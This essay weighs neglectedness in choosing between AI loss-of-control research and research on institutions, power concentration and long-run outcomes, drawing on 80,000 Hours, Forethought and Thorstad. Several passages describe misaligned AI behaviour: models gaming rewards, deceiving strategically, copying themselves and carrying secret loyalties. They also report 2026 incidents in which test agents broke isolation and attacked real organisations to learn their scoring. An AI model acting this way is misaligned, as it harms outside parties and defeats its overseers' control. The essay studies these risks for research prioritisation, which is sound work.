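# Neglectedness and the division of AI safety research between loss of control and long-run civilisational questions

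## What neglectedness means and which two kinds of work are compared

Neglectedness measures how little effort, in people or money, a problem receives. Crowdedness is its opposite. Funders and career advisers who want to do as much good as possible weigh neglectedness alongside a problem's importance and tractability when deciding where an extra researcher or grant should go. In artificial intelligence (AI), it bears on how to divide a limited supply of researchers between two kinds of work. One aims to stop AI systems from escaping human control. The other concerns how institutions, power and values should fare once AI is very capable, even if the systems do what their operators want. Research on control has become a field with its own methods and tests. Few people study the institutional questions, and those who do often find it hard to tell whether they are making progress.

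Suppose a researcher trained in machine learning, who has also published on political institutions, has two job offers. A technical safety team at an AI company wants her to build tests for deceptive behaviour in new models. After a year she would have a set of tests, results for several models, and colleagues who could tell her whether the tests were sound. A small research group wants her to work out which political institutions would still protect ordinary people in an economy that no longer needs their labour, but nobody can tell her in advance what a finished answer would look like.

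She is hypothetical, but jobs like the one at the small group exist. Forethought, a non-profit that studies the transition to superintelligent AI, advertised one in 2025. The advertisement, *(Senior) Research Fellow*, offered senior staff projects in areas that are "poorly understood and pre-paradigmatic", meaning without agreed methods or standards. Applicants had to be able to work without much guidance, since often nobody has thought more deeply about the questions than they have. In an appeal for donations, *Research on how to navigate the transition*, Forethought lists more than 20 research papers from its first year and says that AI companies have drawn on the work in their plans. Another team can at least check a count of deceptive answers on a test, but a commenter on the appeal asked what independently verifiable outcomes would show that Forethought's research was working.

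### Loss-of-control work and long-run questions

*The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) collects many definitions of loss of control and finds no consensus among them. In the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the term covers scenarios in which one or more general-purpose AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. The European Union's Code of Practice for such systems, quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), requires only that people lose the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that even long discussions of the subject fail to establish what control is. It ties control to setting and achieving goals, and on that reading people can already lose some control to systems far below superintelligence.

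The definition of loss of control affects which research belongs to each of the two kinds of work. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) adopts a distinction between active and passive loss of control. In the active form, AI systems get around human oversight or oppose it. In the passive form, people hand important decisions to AI systems, out of trust or because competitors do so, until the decisions become too complex or opaque for anyone to supervise. Passive loss of control involves no disobedience by AI systems, and someone who studies it will spend most of her time on institutions. A comparison of the two fields is clearer if "loss-of-control work" refers only to research meant to keep AI systems from acting against the intentions of the people responsible for them.

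Such work includes alignment, which means trying to make a system pursue the objectives its developers intend. It also includes monitoring and other safeguards to contain a system whose objectives turn out wrong. Uuk and colleagues point out that an unaligned system might still be controllable if the safety measures are good enough. A large part of the work is evaluation, in which researchers test whether models deceive strategically, can copy themselves to other machines, or game the measure that rewards them instead of doing the task. Uuk and colleagues examined 19 such studies, of models released up to mid-2025, and judged that the evidence makes loss of control "weakly plausible", which is a rating of the evidence's quality and direction rather than an estimate of probability. None of the studies scored high on external validity, the degree to which a finding in a test environment carries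 over to real use.

Long-run civilisational questions concern what should happen to institutions, power, values and collective decisions in a world with very capable AI, even if that AI is obedient. One is how to share the wealth AI creates, which Forethought's *How should we navigate explosive AI progress?* lists alongside the control of AI systems as a critical challenge. Others are what moral status digital minds would have and who should govern resources in space. Gradual disempowerment is the step-by-step loss of human influence as AI replaces human participation. It also belongs here because, as Fenwick argues in *Gradual disempowerment* (2025), it may happen even if efforts to prevent power-seeking AI succeed.

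### Cases that fall between

Several problems do not fit on either side. The clearest is a seizure of power in which a small group takes over a government using AI systems that obey it. Hadshar (2025), in *Extreme power concentration*, a profile for the career-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours, describes how this could happen through secret loyalties, where a model appears to behave as intended while it serves a single person or faction. The remedies she finds promising include alignment audits, which search a model for hidden aims, and better information security inside AI companies. The technical safety team in the example above would know how to do both. But she also names forces that audits would not address, such as the replacement of human workers and the feedback loops that could give one developer a very large lead.

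In *Updates to our list of the world's most pressing problems* (2025), 80,000 Hours added AI-enabled power grabs near the top of its list, which risks from AI had headed since 2016. It was unsure how likely or severe such power grabs could be, but thought they might deserve an extra person even more than AI takeover does, because so few people worked on them. It also acknowledged that the problem might add little if people dealt adequately with the others on the list.

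Governing AI companies also involves both kinds of work. Requiring a company to test its models before release helps keep the models under control, while limiting what its chief executive may order them to do addresses the distribution of power. Among people who worry about a deliberate seizure of power, according to *New 80k problem profile extreme power concentration*, some mainly fear the head of an AI company and others a head of state. Giving the state more authority over the company would reassure the first group and alarm the second, and better control of the models would not settle their disagreement.

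Training also gives AI systems values, and a project on those values can include both kinds of work. Forethought's plans for 2026 include research on AI character and on model specifications, the documents in which a developer sets out how a model should behave. *Forethought*, an Effective Altruism Forum page that collects the organisation's posts, lists one from 2026 titled "AI should be a good citizen, not just a good assistant". Getting a model to follow its specification is an alignment problem, but deciding what standards of good citizenship the specification should contain is a question about values and institutions that would remain even if alignment were perfect.

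### The three-factor formula

To compare problems as different as these, 80,000 Hours uses a framework that Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, first created. The quantity of interest is marginal value: the expected good done by one more unit of effort, such as a year of work or a dollar, given what others already do. 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* breaks it into three ratios:

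good done / extra unit of effort = (good done / % of problem solved) × (% of problem solved / % increase in effort) × (% increase in effort / extra unit of effort)

The ratios are importance, tractability and neglectedness, in that order (80,000 Hours calls importance "scale" and tractability "solvability"). The percentage of the problem solved is the denominator of the importance ratio and the numerator of the tractability ratio, so it cancels. The percentage increase in effort also cancels between tractability and neglectedness, which leaves the good done per extra unit of effort. The cancellation works for any numbers, so people who disagree about a conclusion must disagree about the estimates they put in.

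Neglectedness is the easiest of these to estimate, because it depends only on how much effort already goes into the problem. Adding one person to a field of N people increases that effort by 100/N per cent. Tractability is the hardest, because it requires a forecast. *Changes to how 80,000 Hours prioritises the world's problems* explains that 80,000 Hours once scored tractability qualitatively, then redefined it as the percentage of the problem that doubling resources would solve. Using this definition to estimate the effect of one extra person requires an assumption about how returns change as resources grow. 80,000 Hours assumes that returns are roughly logarithmic, so each doubling adds about the same progress.

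The following numbers are illustrative. A large field has 600 people and a small one has 20, and solving either problem would do the same amount of good. In the last column, the small field is 30 times less tractable than the large one.

| | Large field | Small field, equally tractable | Small field, 30 times less tractable |
|---|---|---|---|
| People already at work | 600 | 20 | 20 |
| Increase in effort from one more person | 0.17% | 5% | 5% |
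| Share of problem solved by 1% more effort | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.0033% |
| Share of problem solved by one more person | 0.017% | 0.5% | 0.017% |

If the two fields are equally tractable, one more person achieves 30 times as much in the small field. They would achieve more in the large field only if the small one were more than 30 times less tractable. This threshold rises in proportion to the importance of the small field's problem, so it would be 90 if solving that problem did three times as much good.

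80,000 Hours would not treat a thirtyfold difference as decisive. It scores each factor on a logarithmic scale where two points stand for a factor of ten, so a factor of 30 is just under three points. It considers a difference of three points or fewer closer to a toss-up, and claims reasonable confidence only from four points, which is a factor of 100. This caution is sensible, since the estimate of tractability can easily be wrong by a factor of 30. Hadshar says so few people have tried to do anything about AI-enabled power concentration that it is hard to tell how tractable the problem is.

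The numbers also depend on how each field is defined. Suppose 20 people work on secret loyalties. Counting them in the small field doubles it to 40 people and cuts its advantage from thirtyfold to fifteenfold, while counting them in the large field changes almost nothing. 80,000 Hours warns that narrowly defined problems tend to score better than broad ones, and that a motivated person could exploit this. It asks people to use the same definition when they estimate importance and neglectedness. Someone would break this rule by claiming the whole value of good institutions after advanced AI but counting only the few researchers with "AI" in their job title.

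Many lawyers, officials and academics work on concentrated power in general, and some of what they learn will apply to AI. 80,000 Hours usually counts only people who work on a problem directly. It accounts for indirect effort in its tractability estimate, because doubling the direct effort solves less of the problem when others have already tried the promising approaches. A field of 20 specialists should therefore get a lower tractability score if thousands of political scientists work on related questions than if the specialists work alone.

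### The next person and the whole field

The formula gives the value of the next unit of effort but not the right size for a field, and the two can seem to favour different fields. If the small field in the earlier illustration is five times less tractable than the large one, the next person still does six times as much good there. Suppose people then move from the large field to the small one, and a 1% increase in effort keeps solving the same share of each problem as the fields change size. After about 83 moves the advantage is gone, leaving about 517 people in the large field and 103 in the small one. The same inputs therefore support both advising the next researcher to join the small field and concluding that five-sixths of all researchers belong in the large one.

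80,000 Hours makes the corresponding distinction for people who coordinate, in what it calls the portfolio approach. A group should ask how its members would ideally be divided among problems and which way the current division should shift, and each member should ask where she has an advantage over the others. Without this coordination, a hundred researchers could read the same headcount, each act as though no one else had read it, and move in excessive numbers to the same neglected problem.

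Even one person deciding alone has to weigh personal fit as well as the three ratios. 80,000 Hours adds as many as four points for personal fit, a factor of 100 on its scale, and estimates that the top performers in a field often have 10 to 100 times the impact of the median. The researcher with two offers could rationally turn down the small group if she is exceptional at building tests but only passable at theorising about institutions.

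### Three meanings of neglected

In the formula, neglectedness depends only on the absolute amount of effort a problem gets, whereas in ordinary speech a neglected problem is one that gets less effort than it deserves. A problem can be neglected in one sense and not the other. When the small field was five times less tractable, it deserved about 103 people and had 20, so it was neglected in both senses. If it were 60 times less tractable, on the same assumptions it would deserve about 10 people, so the field would have twice as many as it should despite being tiny. A large field can likewise be short of people: 600 researchers would be too few if the problem warranted 6,000. 80,000 Hours' *How we rank the world's most pressing problems* puts the number of people working on AI alignment and control at only around 1,000, and the number on many other AI risks in the tens. These counts alone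 don't show how many people any of these problems deserves.

Mixing up the two senses leads to double counting. To say that a problem gets less effort than it deserves, one must already have judged its importance and tractability. Multiplying that shortfall by importance and tractability then counts both judgements twice.

A problem can also be neglected in the sense that other funders undervalue it, because they care less than you do about the people it affects. The reason effort is scarce matters because 80,000 Hours holds that neglectedness is a good sign only where others neglect the problem for bad reasons. Ageing is its example of neglect for a better reason. Few institutes try to prevent the causes of ageing, partly because many scientists think the problem is very hard. Its example of undervaluation is future generations, and in *How to choose which world problem to focus on*, 80,000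 Hours expects the most neglected problems to involve the groups that the current system protects least. On this argument, if you care about something ten times as much as the average person does, you should expect working on it to have about ten times the impact, judged by your own values.

That argument gives a reason to prefer AI safety to many ordinary causes, but it helps less in choosing between the two kinds of AI safety research, because future people have a stake in both. The two kinds differ in who else has a motive to work on them. A model that follows instructions is easier to sell than one that doesn't, so AI companies have a commercial reason to fund part of the work on control, but no company earns much by working out how to govern resources in space.

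## The case for putting loss of control first

People who would put loss of control first have three main arguments, even though donors and independent researchers could leave the commercially useful part of control work to AI companies. First, preventing extinction would have a permanent effect, while most other attempts to shape the far future come to nothing. Second, good institutions do little for people who have already lost control to AI systems. Third, researchers can test methods of control on current models, some of which have already acted outside their developers' control.

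### Extinction and effects that wash out

Longtermists give great weight to the very distant future, so they need to find actions they can take now that will still matter then. Hutchinson (2026), in *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?*, thinks such actions are rare because she expects most effects to "wash out", sometimes within years and more surely over centuries and millennia. Extinction looks like a clear exception, because it leaves nobody to reverse it. Preventing it in the next decade would affect everything humanity does afterwards.

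Many longtermists think misaligned AI is by far the most likely cause of human extinction. A natural disaster could kill most of humanity and still leave enough survivors to recover, but an AI system might try to kill everyone if people were in its way. Keeping other people alive tends to be useful for a human dictator's goals. Some measures, such as protecting whistleblowers inside AI companies, help against both misaligned AI and people's misuse of AI. Where a researcher has to choose between the two, this reasoning favours work on misaligned AI.

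Hutchinson wrote her post because longtermists seemed to be moving the other way, towards problems such as extreme concentrations of power, and few of them had explained why. Some of the reasons she collected are changes in the world. Ten years ago it seemed plausible that AI would not understand human goals at all. Current models can usually work out what someone wants from a short, vague prompt, and when their goals diverge from ours, we can often understand why, as when a model cheats to complete a task. More people also work on alignment now, so each additional person may add less. AI has improved continuously and fairly fast, which gives some people time to plan how they would control superintelligence but may not give governments time to adapt. She also finds the US federal government unusually opposed to safety legislation and less respectful of the separation of powers than she might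 have expected.

Other causes may have changed people's minds without giving them good reasons to. The turnover of OpenAI's board drew attention to AI companies' pursuit of power, and American politics became more divided. Longtermists also have an incentive to talk about concentrated power, because many people who now worry about AI have no particular interest in the distant future and find concentrated power easier to believe in than extinction. One commenter on the post thought this public appeal could explain the entire shift.

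Hutchinson ended up unsure. Her sense that lasting influence is almost impossible comes from today's world, which superintelligence would make unrecognisable, so she may be wrong to trust it. She also thinks it is easy to treat a modest chance of locking in particular values as zero, and to assume that preventing extinction has a permanent effect when it might not. If humanity died out a few decades later anyway, saving it this decade would have had no lasting effect either. She now gives risks other than extinction somewhat more priority than she used to, and worries that she does so partly out of deference to the people around her.

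### MacAskill's reply

William MacAskill, a philosopher at Forethought, replied in the comments on Hutchinson's post that AI safety is mostly not about extinction in the sense that matters to longtermists. If AI systems took power from humanity, he thinks, the human species would probably survive, and the AI systems would spread to the stars in any case. If a pandemic killed everyone instead, another technological species would probably evolve while the Earth was still habitable. He therefore sees an under 1% chance that an event by 2100 will stop Earth-originating life from ever reaching the stars. He sees an over 50% chance that an event by then will meaningfully affect the long-term value of civilisation, or somewhat less if the effect also has to be predictable.

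Several commenters doubted that people would survive an AI takeover. Tristan Katz thought there were compelling arguments that extinction was the most likely result. Linch expected either fewer than 5% or more than 95% of people to die. MacAskill answered that sustaining all of present civilisation would take about one ten-trillionth of the solar system's resources, and keeping the species alive would take far less. He argued that a few AI systems with a slight wish to preserve humans would therefore be enough, whether their reason was nostalgia, past promises or a use for humans in experiments. If AI disempowers humanity, he puts the chance that the species survives past 2100 at more than 50% and perhaps 80%. His argument applies best to AI systems whose power is already secure, and is less useful for estimating how many people would die during the takeover.

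The two headline percentages are not directly comparable either. A 1% chance of losing the whole value of the future is as bad as a 50% chance of losing 2% of it, so the comparison depends heavily on how large a "meaningful" effect is. The figures also leave out how far a researcher could change either probability. MacAskill counts AI takeover among the events that change the future's value, not among those that leave it empty. His reply therefore removes one reason for ranking work on loss of control above everything else, the claim that only this work prevents extinction, but it gives no reason to stop doing it. He argues separately that the present division of effort is badly out of proportion.

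He develops the point in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025). He thinks another species would more likely than not rebuild civilisation if humans died out and most other mammals survived. He also gives about even odds that aliens would eventually settle our part of the cosmos if no one on Earth did. If both chances are one half, there is only a one-in-four chance that our region stays empty. If these other civilisations would be as good as ours on average, preventing human extinction is worth about 75% less than it first seems.

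Someone who thinks it is hopeless to predict which civilisations will be better than others cannot consistently say that an AI civilisation would be worse than a human one after an AI takeover. But if she can make that judgement, Forethought sees no strong reason why she could not also judge whether the future would go better under American or Chinese dominance.

Those who put loss of control first can answer that human futures resemble one another much more than any of them resembles a future run by AI. This is reasonable if AI systems are likely to have alien goals, but harder to defend if their goals turn out to be mostly intelligible, as Hutchinson reports is the case for current models. MacAskill accepts that human futures may be more alike, but thinks they would still differ dramatically in value.

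### Whether institutions and values can last

MacAskill's figure of over 50% requires that something other than extinction can have very long-lasting effects. His preferred definition of lock-in comes from *AGI and Lock-in*, by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do roughly any intellectual work a person can). They call a feature of society locked in at a given time if its long-run outcome was notably uncertain before then and far fewer outcomes have a non-trivial probability afterwards. A locked-in feature can still change. For example, if one country dominated the world after superintelligence, its government might take many forms over the centuries, but its victory could still have narrowed what was possible.

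Forethought summarises an account of how institutions could become permanent. In this account, a dominant power writes a constitution and aligns an AGI to enforce it. It gives the AGI enough authority over the police and armed forces to do so, or builds military and police robots that obey the constitution themselves. It stores copies of the AGI in many places so that no single disaster destroys them all. The working copies learn and change over time, so the dominant power occasionally reloads the original to check that their goals have not drifted. Two countries could enforce a treaty similarly, provided each could verify what the other's AI systems were aligned to.

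Almost every regime in history has fallen, which seems to count against lock-in. MacAskill compares history to a roulette wheel, which spins unpredictably but eventually comes to rest. Rulers have lost control because they died, the next generation had different values, new technology upset the balance of power, or outsiders conquered them. Advanced AI could weaken each of these causes. Digital minds need not die, people could choose the values of the minds they create, and a society that had already discovered nearly everything would face few technological surprises. Lock-in could also happen in stages. A government that was secure for ten years could use that time to secure the next twenty, and then the next forty. MacAskill expects the variance in the value of the future to fall by about a third this century, mostly because of events other than extinction or AI takeover.

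These mechanisms are better evidence that lock-in is possible than that it is likely. *Weak point in "most important century"*, a post on the weaknesses of its writer's own argument for this century's importance, calls the argument's treatment of lock-in "pretty hand-wavy" and notes that no in-depth technical report backs it. That treatment did draw on Riedel's informal notes, among other support, and Riedel's later paper with Finnveden and Shulman argues the point about lock-in at length. Even so, a ruler who could enforce a constitution for a million years would also have to want to, and to keep power until technology stopped producing surprises. Hutchinson observes that new technology has often overturned established powers, and that technology would change exceptionally fast when very capable AI arrived.

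MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future* also discusses value lock-in, and *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* objects that he conflates two ways in which values might stop changing. An immortal power could take over the world and forbid deviation, or decentralised competition could gradually make the fittest values the most common. The difference matters a great deal when deciding what to research. If a single power takes over, which power it is could shape everything afterwards. If competition selects the values, they might turn out much the same whatever anyone did this century, and research on institutions would have lasting value only if it changed the terms of the competition.

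Space settlement may be the most plausible case of lock-in without a world government. If star systems are much easier to defend than to attack, whoever holds them first could keep them indefinitely. When a commenter raised settlement, Hutchinson replied that later, better probes might overtake the first ones. Overtaking them would be difficult if they already travelled near the speed of light. Forethought estimates that the sun's total output over minutes or hours would be enough to send small craft at that speed to every star system in the Milky Way and to other galaxies.

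### Whether preventing extinction now has lasting value

Hutchinson's contrast also needs the prevention of extinction to have permanent effects, and the philosopher David Thorstad has questioned whether it does. Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, begins with a simple model that Toby Ord and Thomas Adamczewski devised. Each century of human existence has value v, each carries the same risk r of extinction, and nothing valuable follows extinction. The expected value of the future is then

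V = v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r

At a risk of 20% per century, this comes to only four centuries' worth of value. If someone cuts this century's risk by a fraction f, from r to (1 − f)r, without changing later risks, the chance of surviving the century rises by fr. Survivors get v for this century and can expect v(1 − r)/r from later ones, which adds up to v/r. The action is therefore worth fr × v/r, or fv. Even removing all of this century's risk would be worth just one century of human existence, because later centuries would still be as dangerous as before.

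Preventing extinction is worth far more if risk is high now but will soon fall and stay low. Thorstad calls this the time of perils hypothesis. If the dangerous period lasts N centuries and V_safe is the value of a future at the lower level of risk, the same action is worth

fv[1 − (1 − r)^N] + r(1 − r)^(N−1) f V_safe

The first term cannot exceed v, so a very large value must come from the second. The second term shrinks quickly as N grows, because humanity has to survive the rest of the dangerous period to benefit. The table gives his results, in centuries of human existence, for cutting this century's risk by a tenth when risk is 20% per century during the dangerous period.

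| Risk per century afterwards | Danger lasts 2 centuries | 5 centuries | 10 centuries | 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 8.3 | 2.8 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 82 | 26.9 | 0.1 |

Thorstad doubts that risk will fall so far so soon. Greater international unity would help, but some countries already contain more than 5% of the world's population, so uniting all countries would multiply the number of people their governments care about by at most twenty. Settling other planets would protect humanity from asteroids and volcanoes, but most people who think the risk is high attribute only a tiny part of it to those. Thorstad leaves out the possibility that AI itself ends the dangerous period, and his summary on the Effective Altruism Forum limits his conclusion to arguments that do not appeal to AI.

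People who put loss of control first usually do appeal to it. They can argue that reliably controlled AI systems would help to manage every other danger, and that this could happen within decades. If they are right, the relevant part of the table is the left-hand side, where preventing extinction is worth most. But some lasting institution or arrangement would still have to keep risk low for thousands of centuries afterwards, perhaps a treaty, a world government or settlements around many stars. Ben Millwood, another commenter on Hutchinson's post, argued that if space settlement protects humanity from extinction, it may preserve ideas and social structures in the same way. He accepted that someone could still reasonably think survival is special. One reason to think so is that many different arrangements could keep people alive, whereas a particular set of values lasts only if the institutions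 that carry it last.

Suppose, for example, that risk settles at 0.1% per century, so that survivors can expect about 1,000 more centuries. Raising the chance of survival by one percentage point is then worth about 10 centuries. A one-point increase in the chance of an institution that makes each later century 50% better is worth about 5 centuries if the institution lasts as long as civilisation does, but only about 0.05 if it has a 10% chance of collapsing each century. If it made each century ten times as good, the figures would be about 90 and 0.9. So survival should take priority if institutions decay at anything like their historical rate, but institutions should take priority if they can last and the future could be many times better than the default.

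The value of preventing a takeover also depends on how large other risks are. Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, shows this with an earlier estimate that, on one set of assumptions, reducing biological risks cost at most $5 per year of human life saved. When Thorstad added an extinction risk of 20% per century from all sources, the cost rose to between $50 and $200, because many of the people saved would soon die of something else. By the same reasoning, each success against war or engineered pandemics makes loss-of-control work more valuable. His calculation covers only extinction, so it leaves out the risk of a permanent dictatorship.

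Long-term effects are also hard to predict, which probably counts more against institutional research. Harris, summarising Thorstad's paper "The scope of longtermism", lists three reasons why such effects may seldom decide what we should do: our actions may have no persistent effects, we may be unable to predict the effects that do persist, and we may fail to recognise the best option when we have it. A researcher who wants AI systems to stay under human control at least knows which outcome she is trying to avoid, whereas someone designing institutions for digital minds could make those institutions last and later discover that they were the wrong ones. In a talk also called *The scope of longtermism*, Thorstad still grants that a philanthropist free to choose any cause could do far worse than fund a longtermist one.

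### What has to come first

The argument for solving control first applies even if losing control would not cause extinction, because human institutions need AI systems that comply with them. A country could pass a well-designed law for sharing the wealth that AI creates, but the law would be worthless if the AI systems running the economy ignored it. Even the plan for an AGI-enforced constitution requires an AGI that reliably pursues the goal its makers intended.

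Ord, whose book *The Precipice* is about threats to humanity's future, recommends a similar sequence for existential risks in general. *What is existential security* quotes his three phases. Humanity should first reach existential security, in which risk is low and stays low, then undertake a "long reflection" on what kind of future would be best, and only after that try to achieve its potential. According to the review of *The Precipice* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he puts the existential risk over the next hundred years at one in ten from AI and one in six from all causes. On those figures, AI is the largest source of the risk that humanity would need to reduce in the first phase.

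This is a good argument that people must keep control if they are to choose their institutions later, but it does not settle which problem the next researcher should work on. Let p be the chance that people keep control, and q the chance that they build good institutions if they do. The chance of a good outcome is p × q. If p is 80% and q is 20%, adding a percentage point to q raises the chance of a good outcome by 0.8 points, while adding one to p raises it by only 0.2. If p is 10% and q is 50%, adding a point to p does five times as much good as adding one to q. Control comes first in both cases, but the better choice for a researcher depends on the two probabilities and on how much her work could change each of them. Someone who thinks AI takeover is nearly certain without more research has a strong case for working on control, but the order of events does not provide one for someone who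 thinks takeover is fairly unlikely.

Ord's first phase also covers more than loss of control. *What is existential security* takes existential security to mean that humanity's long-term potential is preserved and protected. A dictatorship that could never be overthrown would destroy much of that potential even if it killed no one, so preventing one belongs in the first phase. Security measures could cause the same problem. If avoiding catastrophe required worldwide surveillance and policing, people would have to decide during the first phase who ran them and how they could end, and a bad decision might rule out the second phase.

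Institutions can also affect the chance of losing control. Bella, a commenter on Hutchinson's post, suggested that a totalitarian ruler might hand more power to AI to stay in office, which would make an AI takeover more likely to succeed. She also thought that alignment would be harder if governments and ambitious individuals believed that advanced AI would help them. In these cases, limits on human power would help people keep control of AI.

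Even complete success with alignment might not be enough. *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* says people can probably solve it, at least in the sense of building AI that follows a particular person's intentions, but questions whether to keep helping with that project. The order argument supports such work only if people who keep control of AI would then use it tolerably well. Whether to start work on institutions now or wait until control is secure depends partly on how much future AI systems could help.

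### Testable work and the incidents of 2026

A researcher who designs a way to monitor AI systems can test it on a current model, see which deceptive behaviour it misses, and revise it. Researchers cannot test political institutions for an economy without human labour in the same way, because no such economy exists. Quick feedback makes progress more likely and shows researchers when to abandon an approach. In the three-factor formula, this advantage is part of tractability, so it should not count again as a separate reason to prefer work that is easy to measure.

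Whether safety work has a permanent benefit depends partly on how urgent it is. Vasco Grilo, commenting on Hutchinson's post, pointed out that a permanent outcome does not make every contribution to it permanent. Even if the European Union's ban on battery cages for hens lasts for ever, an extra $10,000 of campaigning would probably have made no difference to the number of caged hens a million years from now, because the ban would have come only a little later without it. Similarly, finding a method of control two years earlier has a lasting benefit only if someone would otherwise have lost control or made an irreversible decision during those two years. If dangerous systems are close, two years could matter enormously.

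Incidents in 2026 suggest that loss-of-control risks are at least closer than laboratory results could show. *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (OpenAI, 2026) concludes that AI agents OpenAI was testing were probably responsible for an attack in July on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI worked this out a week after the attack ended and four days after Hugging Face had disclosed it. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated with one another and about 700 had joined the attack, apparently mainly to learn how the test would be scored. Also in July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during tests it had set up wrongly (*Anthropic says Claude models breached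 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, Anadolu Agency, 2026).

These cases partly answer Uuk and colleagues' doubt about external validity, because the victims were real organisations. But the agents were taking part in evaluations, and the developers were able to contain them, so the incidents fall short of loss of control as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines it. They fit the European code's definition better, because for a time the developers could not reliably direct their systems.

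Much of what went wrong was a failure to apply what developers already knew. Agents under test should be isolated, someone should check the isolation, and a company should notice an attack by its own systems before the victim announces it. More security staff, stricter procedures and people with the authority to stop a test would address those failures faster than more published research. The agents' behaviour, however, does need research. Researchers have long known that models may game the measure used to reward them, but that knowledge has not given developers a dependable way to stop capable agents from attacking outsiders in order to do it.

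The incidents therefore strengthen the case for some kinds of loss-of-control work more than others. They give the researcher with two job offers a reason to join the technical safety team if she would work on why agents exceed their authority and how to prevent it. That reason is weaker if her tests would mostly confirm that agents do this, because the developers' own reports have already established it.

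## The case for moving effort to institutions and long-run outcomes

The case for moving effort to institutions rests on two claims. The first is that decisions about power, wealth and work could go badly even if developers fixed everything that the incidents of 2026 exposed and their agents never again exceeded their authority. The second is that too few people are preparing for those decisions.

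Advocates of this shift give different reasons for it. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse of Forethought expect AI to speed up technology so much that governments will face a century's worth of hard decisions in about ten years. Jan Kulveit and colleagues think institutions serve people largely because they depend on people's work and cooperation, and that AI could remove that dependence even if it improves slowly. In 2020, Andrew Critch worried about what happens when many AI systems interact, each faithfully serving its own user. A researcher could accept one of these arguments and reject the others, and each argument supports rather different projects.

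### A century of technology in a decade

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) estimate that human research effort grows by about 4% a year, while AI research effort could grow far faster. Each year, the hardware available for running models grows about 2.5 times and the cost of running a model of a given ability falls about tenfold, so companies could run about 25 times as many copies as the year before. That is growth of 2,400% a year, or 600 times the human rate. The difference hardly matters while AI contributes little to research, but once AI systems together do about as much research as all human scientists, total research effort will grow nearly as fast as AI research effort.

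Doubling research effort produces less than double the progress, because researchers working in parallel duplicate one another's work and discoveries become harder as the easy ones run out. Allowing for both effects, MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that effort must grow about 600-fold over ten years, nearly doubling every year, to produce a century's worth of progress at the recent pace. In their conservative scenario, training runs have stopped growing by the time AI matches human researchers, and AI does not accelerate its own improvement. Effort still grows fivefold a year, or about ten million-fold in a decade.

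The step from thinking to technology is the most doubtful. Having more minds plan a drug trial does not shorten the trial itself. MacAskill and Moorhouse answer that mathematics and computer science need few physical experiments, that simulations could replace some experiments in other fields, and that AI could design the remaining ones much better. To allow for physical delays, they raise the required growth in effort to 10,000-fold, which is still a thousand times less than the growth in their conservative scenario. But this allowance is a guess, and if experiments set the pace in most fields, even a vast amount of extra thinking would add little. MacAskill and Moorhouse conclude that a century of progress in a decade is more likely than not, unless countries agree to slow AI down.

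Their figures date from March 2025, when the length of machine-learning tasks that models could complete was doubling about every seven months. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days. This faster pace makes it more plausible that AI will match human researchers soon, but it does not reduce the time a drug trial takes.

To show why speed matters, MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the events of 1925 to 2025 happening ten times as fast. The United States drops an atomic bomb on Hiroshima three months after starting the Manhattan Project. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the real negotiations, thought they would have taken a much riskier course if they had been forced to decide within 24 hours. Elections, court cases and treaty negotiations would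 not speed up with the technology, so institutions would have less time to learn from each mistake before the next decision.

### The grand challenges

MacAskill and Moorhouse call a development a "grand challenge" if how it is handled significantly affects the value of present and future life. They describe nine and add a category for challenges nobody has foreseen.

| Challenge | Example |
|---|---|
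| AI takeover | Misaligned systems disempower the people trying to control them |
| Highly destructive technologies | Engineered pathogens, or swarms of insect-sized armed drones |
| Concentration of power | A ruler replaces soldiers and officials with obedient AI |
| Value lock-in | A regime creates AI supporters whose loyalty never wavers |
| AI agents and digital minds | Societies must decide on legal rights for AI systems that may be conscious |
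| Space governance | One country takes most of the solar system's usable resources |
| New competitive pressures | Countries that skip safety precautions outgrow those that take them |
| Epistemic disruption | AI persuades people of falsehoods, or people ignore good advice from AI |
| Abundance | A few owners keep wealth that could have benefited everyone |
| Unknown unknowns | New discoveries in science or ethics overturn existing plans |

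Only the first challenge is plainly about loss of control. MacAskill and Moorhouse think it still gets too little attention, but object to treating it as the only one that matters. They also argue that people cannot leave all the others for aligned superintelligence to solve. But a list this broad does not show what the next researcher should work on. To decide that, someone has to work out what can be done about a particular challenge.

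Space governance is a useful example because it sounds remote. The Earth intercepts only about one two-billionth of the Sun's output, so industry in space could eventually become far larger than industry on Earth. A country that built it first could dominate the others without attacking them or even making them poorer. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare this with Russia, which used better weapons, among other advantages, to expand its territory 50-fold between the mid-1500s and 1900. Modern Russia still draws much of its power from that land, despite several changes of regime.

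International law could make such an outcome less likely. If a treaty clearly prohibited one country from seizing resources in space, other countries would be more likely to intervene while they were still strong enough to do so. The treaty could ban such claims outright or require approval from the United Nations. It could also include a rule that takes effect only when the space economy reaches 1% of the size of the Earth's. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest requiring broad international consent for missions beyond the solar system. They expected countries to negotiate major new agreements on space by around 2027, and the last comparable treaty had stood almost unchanged for nearly 60 years.

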